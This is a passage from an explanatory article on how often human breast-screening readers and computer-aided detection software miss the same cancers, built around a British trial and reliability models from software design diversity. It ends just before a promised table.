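# Human and Machine Error in Computer-Aided Breast Screening: Models of Correlated Failure

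## The reader, the prompt and the trial behind the models

Breast screening uses routine X-rays to find cancer early in women who have no symptoms. In computer-aided detection, software marks places on the X-rays that might be cancer, but a radiologist or another trained professional still makes the decision. Both the professional and the software miss some cancers, so how much the software can help depends partly on how often each fails and partly on whether they fail on the same women. Between 2003 and 2013, reliability engineers at City University London developed mathematical models of this overlap. Much of their data came from one British trial, in which the software had made no measurable difference on average.

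### Reading a screening mammogram

England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years, according to NHS Digital's *Breast Screening Programme, England*. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women aged 45 and over and found 19,291 cancers, a rate of 9.0 per thousand women according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026).

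A visit typically yields four images, two views of each breast, which together make up one case. The person who examines them, called the reader, is a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images), a breast clinician, or a radiographer with extra training. The reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. According to NHS England (2025), the English programme recalled 68,664 women in 2023/24, of whom 16,677, or about one in four, were found to have cancer.

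A reader can miss a cancer by sending the woman back to routine screening (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by recalling a healthy woman (a false positive), causing her worry and further tests, sometimes a biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader does not recall. A reader who recalls at the slightest doubt will have higher sensitivity but lower specificity. Because cancers are so rare in screening, losing one percentage point of specificity means recalling about ten more healthy women per thousand screened, slightly more than the number of cancers the programme finds in the same thousand.

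Some missed cancers are later found as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. An interval cancer does not prove that a reader made a mistake, since the tumour may have grown after the screening visit or been invisible on the images. Reviewers have to re-examine the earlier films to find out.

UK programmes use two readers to reduce misses. *Breast screening*, the official guidance on image reading in England, makes double reading mandatory and requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year. When the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, a step called arbitration. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial report, notes in its background that two readers find more small cancers than one. British researchers analysed the records of 805,206 women at 33 centres and found that double reading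 with arbitration detected more cancers and led to fewer recalls than single reading, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms*. The second reader catches cancers that the first one missed, and the arbitrator, who mostly sees cases already flagged, can only remove false alarms.

The English guidance also lets a screening service hide the first reader's opinion from the second. It cites evidence that this blind reading raises sensitivity but somewhat lowers specificity, and it notes that the paperwork often reveals the first opinion anyway. So even with two human readers, it is unclear how independent the second reading is, and the question is more pressing when the second reading comes from a machine.

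### The CAD tool

The British trial used the R2 ImageChecker M1000, from R2 Technology of Los Altos, California. It is computer-aided detection (CAD) software from the generation before deep learning, and US regulators approved it in June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* entry, the radiologist is meant to read the mammogram first. The device then marks regions that may deserve another look, to guard against oversights.

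A scanner digitised the X-ray film, pattern-recognition algorithms searched the digital version, and the software placed marks, called prompts, on a copy. The reader then went back to the original film to examine the prompted areas.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, divide the reader's task into detecting the features that matter and then classifying them as probable cancers or not. The designers meant the tool to help only with detection, by compensating for lapses of attention. Trainers emphatically told users that a prompt was not a judgement about whether the marked feature was cancer, and that they should not neglect the unprompted parts of the image. The low resolution of the prompted copies reinforced this message by giving readers a reason to return to the film.

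Sensitivity and specificity are defined differently for the tool than for the reader because the tool makes no recall decision. Its sensitivity is the share of cancers on which it places a prompt correctly, whether or not it also places prompts elsewhere on the images. It misses a cancer if it places no prompts on the case (an unmarked cancer) or places them only where the cancer is not (a wrongly marked cancer). Its specificity is the share of healthy cases on which it places no prompts.

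Earlier evaluations had put the tool's sensitivity at around 90%, and one study found an average of 2.06 prompts per case. At the current English detection rate, the tool would produce about 2,060 prompts for every thousand women screened and mark about eight of the nine cancers among them. Nearly all the prompts a reader saw in routine screening would therefore be false.

The tool performed worse on the trial's cases than its reputation suggested. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that the tool missed about 16 of the 60 cancers, a sensitivity of roughly 73%, and left only 23% to 41% of the healthy cases unmarked, depending on the batch. The lower sensitivity probably does not mean that earlier evaluations were wrong. Human readers had already missed a third of the trial's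 cancers once, and such cancers may well be hard for software too.

### One system with two components

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi worked at City's Centre for Software Reliability, where researchers had studied how far two different programs built for the same job protect a system against each other's faults. They began studying mammography as part of DIRC, a research collaboration funded by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council to study the dependability of computer-based systems. Peter Ayton, a psychologist at City, joined them, as did Edinburgh researchers who observed readers at work.

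They began by treating the reader and the tool as two components of one system, whose output is the decision to recall or not. The reader makes the final decision, so every wrong decision by the reader is a failure of the system. "Failure" here covers a software bug, an unavoidable limit of pattern recognition, and a reader's reasonable decision on a misleading image. Strigini and colleagues point out that readers may miss well over 10% of cancers, a much higher failure rate than reliability engineers normally deal with.

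Two components can make up for each other's failures through simple redundancy and through diversity. Simple redundancy is the gain from doing an error-prone job twice. If a reader overlooks a cancer through a momentary lapse, a second look will probably catch it, even one of the same kind. Diversity is the gain from a second look that fails on different cases. It matters because errors are only partly random. Some cancers are hard for most readers, and some are hard for a given algorithm.

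An invented example shows how much diversity can matter. Suppose that a reader working alone misses 20 cancers in every 100 and, optimistically, that the reader always acts on a correct prompt. A tool also misses 20 in 100. If all the misses are random slips, the reader and the tool will have only about four misses in common. If the tool misses the same 20 cancers as the reader, it doesn't help. A second tool misses 50 in 100 but prompts all 20 that the reader misses, so a reader using it would miss none. Someone who tested the tools without a reader would choose the first, even though the second helps the reader more. Strigini and colleagues make the same point without numbers, and ask when a designer should accept a less accurate tool to gain diversity.

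A trial that compares readers with and without the tool cannot answer that, because it treats reader and tool as a black box and measures only their combined output. The City group wanted what engineers call a clear-box model, which expresses the failure rate of the whole system in terms of the failure rates of its parts.

One of their reasons was the case mix, the proportions of different classes of case among those readers examine. Cancers make up less than 1% of screening cases. At nine per thousand, showing each reader 60 cancers would take almost 6,700 cases, more than many readers examine in a year. Trials therefore include a much higher proportion of cancers than readers see at work. This may change how readers behave, and the resulting average applies only to the trial's mixture of easy and hard cases. If a model has separate failure rates for each class of case, an analyst can weight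 them by the proportions in a real clinic.

Another reason was that products change. While the British trial was under way, the manufacturer developed at least two new versions of its image-processing algorithms. A black-box result applies only to the version tested, but a clear-box model can be used to make at least a principled guess about the next one.

A reader who comes to trust an improved tool may grow less attentive, so that the failure rates measured with the old version no longer hold. Strigini and colleagues concede this for large changes to the tool. They reply that nobody can run a full trial for each new version and setting, and that a model at least shows where to insert what psychologists know about such adaptation. This seems a fair reply for small changes, but for large ones the model's predictions are only as good as the guess about readers' behaviour they rely on.

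### The trial

The data came from a trial that the UK's Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme funded to find out whether CAD had a place in NHS screening. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports two studies. The first, which supplied the material for the City models, ran from January 2001 to July 2002 at five English screening centres. Its 50 readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. The organisers hoped that, with the tool's help, less qualified readers, especially radiographers, might replace a radiologist as the second reader.

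The readers examined 180 cases in three batches of 60. Of the 180 women, 60 had cancer. Routine screening had found 40 of these cancers, which the organisers took consecutively to avoid selection bias. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists had reviewed and classified as false negatives. The remaining 120 cases were healthy women from the same period. A biopsy or a clear result at the next screening round confirmed whether each woman had cancer.

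Each reader saw all 180 cases twice, at least a week apart, once without prompts (the unprompted condition) and once with them (the prompted condition). The organisers randomised the order of the batches and of the conditions separately for each reader. This design yields up to 9,000 pairs of decisions by the same reader on the same case, with and without the tool, which is more detail than was needed to calculate the trial's averages.

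In both conditions, readers viewed the films on a standard viewer with a printout of the digitised images beside it. In the prompted condition, the printout also showed the prompts. Readers marked suspicious features on the paper, graded the risk, and chose one of four answers: recall, discuss but probably recall, discuss but probably not recall, or no recall. Beforehand, they had learned how often the tool places prompts and seen examples of its typical mistakes. They were told to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the prompts.

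Taylor and colleagues designed the second study, which ran between September 2002 and April 2003, to favour the tool. They used 120 cases, including 44 cancers, all of which a reader had previously missed, and gave preference to cancers that the tool had prompted. Thirty-five readers took part.

| Measure | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First study, sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
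| First study, specificity (95% confidence interval) | 0.81 to 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| Second study, sensitivity (average) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Second study, specificity (average) | 0.86 | 0.87 |

In the first study the prompts made no significant difference to either measure. They did not improve the radiographers' sensitivity either, which had a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81 without prompts and 0.69 to 0.79 with them. In the second study sensitivity rose by three percentage points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 6.4. This falls just short of statistical significance but is compatible with a useful gain, at least on cases chosen to suit the tool. The economic analysis, which used data from both studies, found that prompting increased costs.

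*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports 741 misses among the 2,994 decisions that readers made about cancers without prompts in the first study. That is a sensitivity of about 75%, just below the interval in the trial's own report. The two teams may have treated the "discuss" answers differently. The gap is too small to affect the comparison between conditions, but it is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place of the sensitivity figures.

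The trial differed from clinical practice, so it is uncertain how far its null result applies there. One case in three was a cancer, and the readers decided alone instead of in pairs, without earlier mammograms. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that readers might use prompts better with longer practice, and that routine use could reveal an effect that an experiment cannot. Later studies in clinics examined that question. The City group obtained the trial data and suspected that the average masked effects of the prompts. Alberdi and colleagues later argued that the prompts had improved some decisions and worsened others about equally.

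Taylor and colleagues suggested that the benefit was missing because the tool raised too many false alarms, readers could not use its prompts to help decide what a feature was, and the tool was relatively poor at finding subtle cancers. From an engineer's point of view, the weakness on subtle cancers is the most damaging of these, because readers most need a second look at those cancers.

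## Why reader and machine miss the same cancers

A cancer too faint for most readers may also be too faint for the software, so it will give no prompt where a reader needs one. To measure this overlap, engineers start with the difficulty of each case, which is the probability that a population of readers, or the machine, gets it wrong. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, estimated the difficulty of each cancer in the British trial as the fraction of the 50 readers who missed it without prompts. The average across the 60 cancers was 0.24. Difficulty was 0 for 18 of them, which all 50 readers recalled, and above 0.8 for three others, each missed by more than 40 readers.

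These values depend on who is reading, and would probably be higher for novices reading the same cancers. The tool has its own difficulty for each case, which is the probability that it fails to place a prompt on the cancer. Software gives the same result whenever it processes the same digital image, so for a single image this probability is 0 or 1. For a class of similar cases, such as small faint lumps in dense breasts, it is between 0 and 1 because the tool marks some of them and misses others.

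### Why the averages do not multiply

Suppose that a reader and the tool examine the same cancers separately. On any one cancer, a miss by the tool makes a miss by the reader no more likely, because the reader never sees the tool's result. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Even so, if each misses 14% of cancers overall, the share that both miss need not be 14% of 14%, or about 2%. It will be higher if the cancers that are hard for the reader also tend to be hard for the tool.

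Let a(x) be the probability that the reader misses cancer x, b(x) the probability that the tool misses it, and p(x) the probability that x is the next cancer to arrive. For cancer x itself, conditional independence allows us to multiply:

P(both miss x) = a(x) × b(x)

To get the rate over all cancers, weight each one by how often it turns up and add the results:

P(both miss) = sum over all x of p(x) × a(x) × b(x)

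This is the average of a product. The tempting shortcut uses the product of the averages, A × B, where A is the reader's average miss rate and B is the tool's. The gap between the two is the covariance:

cov(a, b) = sum over all x of p(x) × [a(x) − A] × [b(x) − B]

Multiplying out the brackets and adding up leaves P(both miss) − A × B on the right-hand side, and therefore:

P(both miss) = A × B + cov(a, b)

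A cancer raises the covariance if it is harder than average for both the reader and the tool, or easier than average for both, because the two brackets then have the same sign. It lowers the covariance if it is harder than average for one and easier than average for the other. If all cancers are equally hard for the reader, or all are equally hard for the tool, the covariance is zero and the shortcut works.

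Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of cancers are easy and 20% are hard, and that the reader and the tool each miss 5% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each then misses 14% overall (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50), and multiplying these two rates gives a joint miss rate of 2.0%. If their misses are independent within each group, however, both miss 0.25% of the easy cancers and 25% of the hard ones, or 5.2% overall (0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.25). The covariance is the difference of 3.2 percentage points, and almost all of the joint misses are hard cancers.

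The same example shows how two components can fail together without either influencing the other. Hard cancers make up 20% of all cancers but 71% of those the tool misses. The reader is also more likely to miss hard cancers, so the reader misses 37% of the cancers the tool misses, compared with 14% of all cancers.

The covariance also depends on the proportion of cancers that are hard. If only 5% were hard and the miss rates within each class stayed the same, the covariance would fall from 3.2 points to 1.0. So a covariance measured on one set of mammograms doesn't apply to one with a different proportion of hard cancers.

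### The same problem in software

Engineers worked this out for computer programs well before anyone applied it to mammograms. Some safety-critical systems run several programs, written by separate teams to the same specification, and take a vote on their outputs in the hope that the others will outvote one team's mistake. Redundant hardware had long relied on a similar idea. But identical hardware components mostly fail through wear, at different times, while software fails because of design mistakes, and different people may make the same mistake.

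Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a population of programmers and defined a function θ(x), the proportion of them whose programs would fail on input x. They assumed that the teams were as separate as possible, so that each program is a random draw from this population. Both programs then have the same difficulty function, a(x) = b(x) = θ(x), and the covariance turns into a variance:

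P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Unless every possible input is equally hard, the variance in difficulty is positive, and programs written by teams working in isolation will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee thought it unlikely that real inputs would all be equally hard. They compared the situation to tossing two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

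Even one point in 100 can have a huge effect when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no program failed on about 99% of inputs, and the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would reduce failures more than 100,000-fold. With the assumed variation in difficulty, the reduction was only about 100-fold, and getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs instead of five. Eckhardt and Lee chose difficulties that seemed plausible, as they had no data to estimate them.

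*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Systems of three versions that needed two correct answers were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some did worse than some single versions.

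The Eckhardt and Lee result depends on both programs coming from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The general formula with a(x) and b(x) then applies again, and the covariance can be negative. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, explain that managers try to achieve this by making the teams use different algorithms, programming languages or testing methods, so that the inputs that are hard for one team are easier for the other. If one of the methods is worse, a manager must weigh the gain in diversity against a less reliable program (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, 1999, *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*).

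The Littlewood and Miller version is the natural one for a reader and a CAD tool, because a trained eye and a pattern-recognition algorithm use very different methods. They may still find the same cases hard, though. Pairing the reader from the invented example with each of three tools shows how much this matters. That reader misses 5% of easy cancers and 50% of hard ones, where "easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for the reader.

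| Tool | Misses among easy cancers | Misses among hard cancers | Average miss rate | Missed by both reader and tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same cancers hard as the reader | 5% | 50% | 14% | 5.2% |
| Finds all cancers equally hard | 14% | 14% | 14% | 2.0% |
| Does best on the reader's hard cancers | 16.25% | 5% | 14% | 1.15% |

All three tools have a sensitivity of 86%, but the tool that has difficulty with the same cancers as the reader leaves more than four times as many cancers missed by both as the tool that does best on hard cancers.

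The theory also doesn't show which of these tools a given product resembles. Eckhardt and Lee noted that their result is an average over many possible programs, and that two particular programs may well fail on entirely different inputs. Someone has to measure how much the failures of a particular tool overlap with those of a particular set of readers.

### The parallel detection model

Strigini and colleagues first modeled the tool's intended use, in which the reader examines the films before looking at the prompts. Ideally, the reader gives a prompted feature as much attention and skill as one they noticed themselves. A cancer therefore gets proper consideration if either the reader or the tool detects it, which engineers call a parallel arrangement. Classification depends on the reader alone.

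In this "parallel detection" model there are two ways to miss a cancer. Either the tool fails to mark it and the reader overlooks it, or at least one of them detects it and the reader then misclassifies it as harmless:

P(miss) = P(tool fails and reader overlooks) + P(at least one detects, and reader misclassifies)

If all these failures were independent, three numbers would be enough. Write M for the tool's miss rate, H for the rate at which readers overlook cancers, and C for the rate at which they misclassify cancers that they have examined:

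P(miss) = M × H + C × (1 − M × H)

Strigini and colleagues did not expect independence to hold. With conditional independence at the detection step, the covariance comes in as before:

P(neither detects) = M × H + cov(M, H)

Here the covariance is between how difficult each cancer is for the reader and how difficult it is for the tool. In the invented example given earlier, the reader overlooks 5% of easy cancers and 50% of hard ones, and the tool fails to mark the same proportions. If the reader also misclassifies 10% of all the cancers they examine, they miss 22.6% of cancers when working alone. The tool would reduce this to 11.8% if detection failures were independent. With the covariance, it reduces it only to 14.7%, removing about a third of the misses instead of nearly half. A perfect tool would still leave the 10% that the reader misclassifies.

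### The overlap in the trial

The British trial is unusually well suited to measuring how often reader and tool fail on the same cancers, because every reader saw every cancer without prompts and the tool had processed the same cancers. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) counted how often both failed among the readers' 2,994 unprompted decisions about cancers.

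| Outcome | Decisions | Share of 2,994 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool missed the cancer | 748 | 0.250 |
| Reader without prompts missed it | 741 | 0.247 |
| Both missed it, if failures were independent | 185 | 0.062 |
| Both missed it, as observed | 427 | 0.143 |
| Reader with prompts missed it | 724 | 0.242 |

Alberdi and colleagues give the rates 0.247, 0.143 and 0.242. They did not publish 0.250, which comes from dividing their counts, or 0.062, which comes from multiplying the two miss rates. They appear to have swapped the labels "with CAD" and "without CAD" for the cancers in their table of counts. Their text, their table of error rates and the counts that Povyakalo and colleagues gave in 2013 are all consistent with 741 misses without prompts.

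Joint misses were more than twice as common as independence predicts, since the covariance, 0.081, was larger than the product of the two miss rates. Unaided readers missed 57% of the cancers the tool had missed, compared with 14% of those it had marked. Prompts can't have caused this, as readers in the unprompted condition had none. Some readers had seen the same case with prompts a week or more earlier, but memory seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

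In the British trial, the tool marked 75% of the cancers, but only 314 of the readers' 741 misses were on cancers it had marked, so prompts could have prevented at most 42% of the misses. Alberdi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Warren Burhenne's group, who estimated that prompting could have cut a miss rate of 21% by as much as 77%. That would be true of a tool whose failures had little to do with the readers'.

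Even this estimate is optimistic. Alberdi and colleagues assumed that readers would recall every cancer that the tool had correctly prompted and every cancer that they had recalled on their own. The miss rate with prompts would then have been 0.143, a gain in sensitivity of about ten percentage points. The actual rate was 0.242. Readers made 17 fewer misses with prompts than without, out of a possible reduction of 314.

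If reader and machine missed cancers independently, together they would miss a proportion of 0.250 × 0.247, or 0.062. The miss rate with the tool was 0.242. Some cancers are hard for both to detect, which accounts for the rise from 0.062 to 0.143, a little under half of the gap. The rest comes from how readers responded to the prompts.

Some of that remainder may arise because the 741 unaided misses include cancers the reader noticed but judged harmless, as well as cancers the reader never noticed. In the parallel detection model, a prompt can correct an oversight but not a misjudgement. The figure of 0.247 therefore overestimates H, the rate of overlooking, and 0.143 does not measure how often both reader and tool failed to detect a cancer.

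The model also gives a rough estimate of how many misses were oversights and how many were misclassifications. Readers with prompts missed 12.4% of the cancers that the tool had correctly marked. If they examined every prompted feature, as the model requires, all those misses were misclassifications. Without prompts, readers missed 14.0% of the same cancers. The difference implies that unaided readers overlooked only about 2% of these cancers, leaving few oversights for prompts to prevent, and that nearly all their other misses were misclassifications. The estimate is fragile, because the difference between 12.4% and 14.0% is not statistically significant and because readers used to seeing many false prompts may have ignored some of the correct ones.

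The overlap was much weaker for false alarms. Unaided readers recalled 18.9% of the healthy cases the tool had marked and 15.5% of those it had not. The tool marked more than four in five healthy cases, so a mark on one was a poor sign that the images looked suspicious to a human.

### Which cancers were hard for both

The counts show that reader and tool failed together but not why. To examine the role of difficulty, Povyakalo and colleagues classed 15 cancers as difficult, because at least half of the readers had missed them without prompts, and the other 45 as easy. They also split the readers into the six best at telling cancers from healthy cases (measured by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and the other 44, and compared each group's sensitivity with the tool's.

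| | Easy cancers (45) | Difficult cancers (15) |
|---|---|---|
| The 44 other readers, without prompts | 0.898 | 0.293 |
| The six best readers, without prompts | 0.922 | 0.404 |
| The tool alone | 0.822 (37 of 45) | 0.267 (4 of 15) |

The differences within each column are not statistically significant, but all three differences between the columns are. The best readers and the software also tended to miss the cancers that the average reader missed. Povyakalo and colleagues call this overlap a weakness in a decision support tool.

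The tool's successes in the table add up to 41 cancers, but elsewhere in the same paper Povyakalo and colleagues say it correctly prompted 45, which fits the 2005 counts. Whether the four missing cancers were easy or difficult, the tool did worse on difficult cancers. If all four were difficult, it prompted 8 of 15 difficult cancers, or 53%, which is still far below its 82% on easy ones. If all four were easy, the gap is wider than the table shows.

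The same pattern appears when the trial's cancers are grouped by whether routine screening had found them, a grouping that does not depend on how the trial's own readers did. The tool correctly prompted 36 of the 40 cancers that routine screening had found, or 90%, the sensitivity that earlier evaluations had led people to expect, but only nine of the 20 that routine screening had missed. A manufacturer who tests a tool only on cancers that readers have found will therefore overestimate its sensitivity and learn little about how it does on the cancers for which a reader needs it.

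Alberdi and colleagues concluded from this overlap that a manufacturer could tune a tool to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer readers tend to miss, even if its average sensitivity and specificity did not improve, and perhaps adjust it to each reader. They cautioned that the gain depends on how far a given algorithm allows such tuning. Some cancers barely show on the X-ray, so there may also be a limit that no tuning can overcome.

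### Why the engineers gave up the model

Strigini and colleagues set out the parallel detection model in 2003 and rejected it in the same paper, before publishing an analysis of the trial. They objected to the model's assumptions about the reader, which a covariance term can't correct.

Engineers who model hardware can usually test each component separately and combine the results. This works for a reader and a tool only if the reader detects and classifies cancers the same way with the tool as without it, and Strigini and colleagues saw no assurance of that. The plentiful data on how readers perform without a tool therefore may not be valid in the equations.

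Researchers also cannot observe where detection stops and classification starts. A reader may not go through two separate steps, and Strigini and colleagues did not know how to identify the output of the detection step, so they had no good way to estimate H and C. The trial's records help somewhat because readers marked suspicious features on the printout. If a reader marked the cancer and then decided against recall, the error was one of judgement. But a reader who noticed the cancer and dismissed it without marking it would leave the same record as a reader who never saw it.

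The most serious objection is that prompts may change how readers classify what they see. A reader may judge a feature differently depending on whether they found it, the tool marked it, or both. In that case conditional independence fails even on a single fixed cancer, and the equations have no term for the change in judgment. They also can't represent harm, such as when a reader who was about to recall a woman sees no prompt and changes their mind. As long as the reader overlooks and misclassifies at the same rates as before, a tool can only lower the miss rate or leave it unchanged.

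Strigini and colleagues suggested that designers might write procedures that force readers to behave as the model requires. For example, software could withhold the prompts until the reader has recorded a decision. The trial relied on instructions alone, so readers could look at the films and the prompts at the same time. Because there was no evidence that readers kept the steps separate, Strigini and colleagues wanted a model that used only what an observer can record, which is whether the tool marked the cancer and whether the reader recalled the woman.

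## A model in which the prompt influences the reader

Strigini and colleagues proposed a replacement model that assumes the reader looks at the films and the prompts together. This is quicker than reading the films, checking the prompts and then reconsidering, but the prompts may bias the reader. Alberdi and colleagues report that the Edinburgh researchers' observations of readers at work helped the team avoid unrealistic assumptions when choosing a model.

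Strigini and colleagues called this arrangement "sequential" because the tool processes the images first and the reader then works from the films and any prompts the tool has added. In their model, the prompts may affect any part of the reader's work, which is not divided into noticing and judging.

### Splitting the reader's misses by what the tool did

Take a cancer at random. The tool either marks it or misses it, so the reader's miss rate is a weighted average of two rates:

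P(reader misses) = P(reader misses, given that the tool marks) × P(tool marks) + P(reader misses, given that the tool misses) × P(tool misses)

In the British trial, readers using prompts missed 12.4% of the cancers that the tool had marked and 59.4% of those it had missed. The tool marked three quarters of the cancers, so the readers' overall miss rate with prompts was 0.75 × 12.4% + 0.25 × 59.4%, or 24.2%. If the two rates were equal, readers would do as well, on average, on cancers the tool missed as on those it marked.

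A trial could refute the parallel detection model by showing that prompts made readers worse, but it could not refute the sequential equation, which is a rule of probability that holds for any two events. Some pair of rates will describe any effect that prompts have on readers. The equation becomes a prediction only when someone assumes that the reader's two rates will stay the same after the tool or the mix of cases changes.

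Difficulty enters as it did before. For each class of cases x, p(x) is again its share of the case mix and b(x) the tool's miss rate. The reader now needs two miss rates: g(x) for cancers that the tool has marked, and w(x) for cancers that it has missed. Then:

P(reader misses) = sum over all x of p(x) × [g(x) × (1 − b(x)) + w(x) × b(x)]

Strigini and colleagues let x stand for a class of similar cases. It could in principle stand for a single case, but every case is different, and nobody can estimate three rates for each one. The tool also always gives the same output for a given image, so an observer can measure g(x) or w(x) for that image but never both. Ideally, the cases in a class would be practically indistinguishable in how hard they are for the reader and for the tool. In practice, an analyst would sort cases by a few easily identified features and keep the number of classes small.

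Even a small number of classes may be too many. The tool missed 15 of the trial's 60 cancers, so the estimate of w rests on 15 women. If an analyst divided them among four classes, each class would have three or four. Fifty readers judged each of these cancers, which makes the estimate precise for those particular women but provides little information about the next woman in the same class.

### A floor, a slope and a covariance

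Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms with b(x) gives a simpler form:

P(reader misses) = sum over all x of p(x) × [g(x) + b(x) × t(x)], where t(x) = w(x) − g(x)

Strigini and colleagues call t(x) an "importance index", citing the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum's 1969 work on how much each component matters to a system. If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the tool is right. If it is 0, the reader is equally likely to be right whether or not the tool is. The algebra also allows negative values, which would mean that readers do better on the cancers the tool misses, so improving the tool would lead readers to miss more cancers.

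For a single class, the reader's miss rate plotted against the tool's is a straight line with intercept g(x) and slope t(x). With a perfect tool, the reader would still miss a fraction g(x) of the cancers in that class, and only a change in the reader could lower that fraction. If t(x) is 0.5, cutting the tool's miss rate by ten percentage points cuts the reader's by five.

The line stays the same only if readers keep reacting to the tool's successes and failures as they did before. Strigini and colleagues thought this plausible for small improvements, because readers see so few of the tool's misses that they may not notice a change. A rough calculation supports them. A reader who examines 5,000 cases a year, at nine cancers per thousand, sees about 45 cancers. A tool that marks 90% of cancers will miss four or five of these, and a tool with a tenth as many misses will miss about one every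 two years. Few people could detect that difference from experience. But readers also hear about a tool from trainers and manufacturers, who would surely mention the improvement.

Averaging over classes brings back the problem of the average of a product. Write G, B and T for the averages of g(x), b(x) and t(x) over the case mix:

P(reader misses) = G + B × T + cov(b, t)

In this model, the covariance is between the tool's difficulty and how much the reader's success depends on the tool, rather than between the reader's difficulty and the tool's, as in the parallel detection model. It is positive if the tool fails most often on the classes where the reader depends on it most, and the miss rate is then higher than the three averages alone would give. A designer gains most by improving the tool on classes with a high t(x), as long as those classes are not too rare.

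### Choosing what to improve

Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with an invented example. They considered its orders of magnitude realistic, but the numbers describe no real tool.

| | Easy cancers | Hard cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses, b(x) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader misses when the tool marks, g(x) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
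| Reader misses when the tool misses, w(x) | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Importance index, t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader misses overall | 0.143 | 0.605 |

The last row is calculated from the rows above it. For example, the value for hard cancers is 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.605. Weighting by the clinic's case mix gives an overall miss rate of 0.189, compared with 0.235 for the trial's mix.

Suppose the designers can cut the tool's misses tenfold on either the easy cancers or the hard ones. Easy cancers are nine times as common, which is a reason to target them. The next table compares the two options in the clinic. Strigini and colleagues calculated the reader's miss rates for the first three rows, and the remaining figures follow from their numbers.

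| Version of the tool | Tool's own miss rate | Reader's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.104 | 0.189 |
| Tenfold fewer misses on easy cancers | 0.047 | 0.187 |
| Tenfold fewer misses on hard cancers | 0.067 | 0.171 |
| Perfect tool | 0 | 0.166 |

Among 1,000 cancers in the clinic, the improvement on easy cancers adds correct prompts to 57. Readers would have recalled nearly all of these women without the prompts, and because t(x) is only 0.04, they recall about two more. The improvement on hard cancers adds correct prompts to 37, but readers recall about 18 more women.

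The improvement on hard cancers also achieves most of the reduction in misses that a better tool could bring. A perfect tool would prevent only about five more misses per thousand, and the other 166 would remain unless readers responded differently to correct prompts.

In the clinic, G is 0.166, B is 0.104 and T is 0.086. The averages alone would give a miss rate of 0.175, but the actual rate is 0.189. The difference of 0.014 is the covariance, which arises because the tool fails most on the hard cancers, where t(x) is high.

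### How much of t(x) is influence

The designers' choice makes sense only if marking a hard cancer causes readers to recall it more often. The 0.50 in the table might have another explanation. Strigini and colleagues warned that a class may mix cancers on which reader and tool both tend to succeed with cancers on which both tend to fail. The class's t(x) would then be high even if readers ignored the tool.

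The invented reader and tool from the previous section show how large this effect can be. Each misses 5% of easy cancers and 50% of hard ones. Suppose the reader never sees the tool's output and an analyst puts all the cancers in one class. The reader misses 37% of the cancers that the tool misses and 10% of those it marks, so t is 0.27, although the tool has no influence on the reader. If the analyst separates the easy cancers from the hard ones, t is zero in both classes.

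A short derivation shows where the 0.27 comes from. The rate at which both miss a cancer is A × B + cov(a, b), where A is the unaided reader's average miss rate. Dividing by B gives the reader's miss rate when the tool misses, A + cov(a, b)/B. The reader's other misses, divided by 1 − B, give the rate when the tool marks, A − cov(a, b)/(1 − B). Subtracting one from the other leaves:

t = cov(a, b) / [B × (1 − B)]

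So if the tool has no influence, t is the rescaled covariance of the two difficulties. Any shared difficulty that the classes fail to separate is included in t(x), where it cannot be distinguished from influence. Strigini and colleagues therefore preferred to call t(x) a "coherence index", a measure of how closely the reader's successes and failures follow the tool's, whatever the cause.

The British trial allows a direct check because the same readers judged the same cancers with and without prompts. The miss rates in the next table come from Alberdi and colleagues, and the gaps and differences are calculated from them by subtraction.

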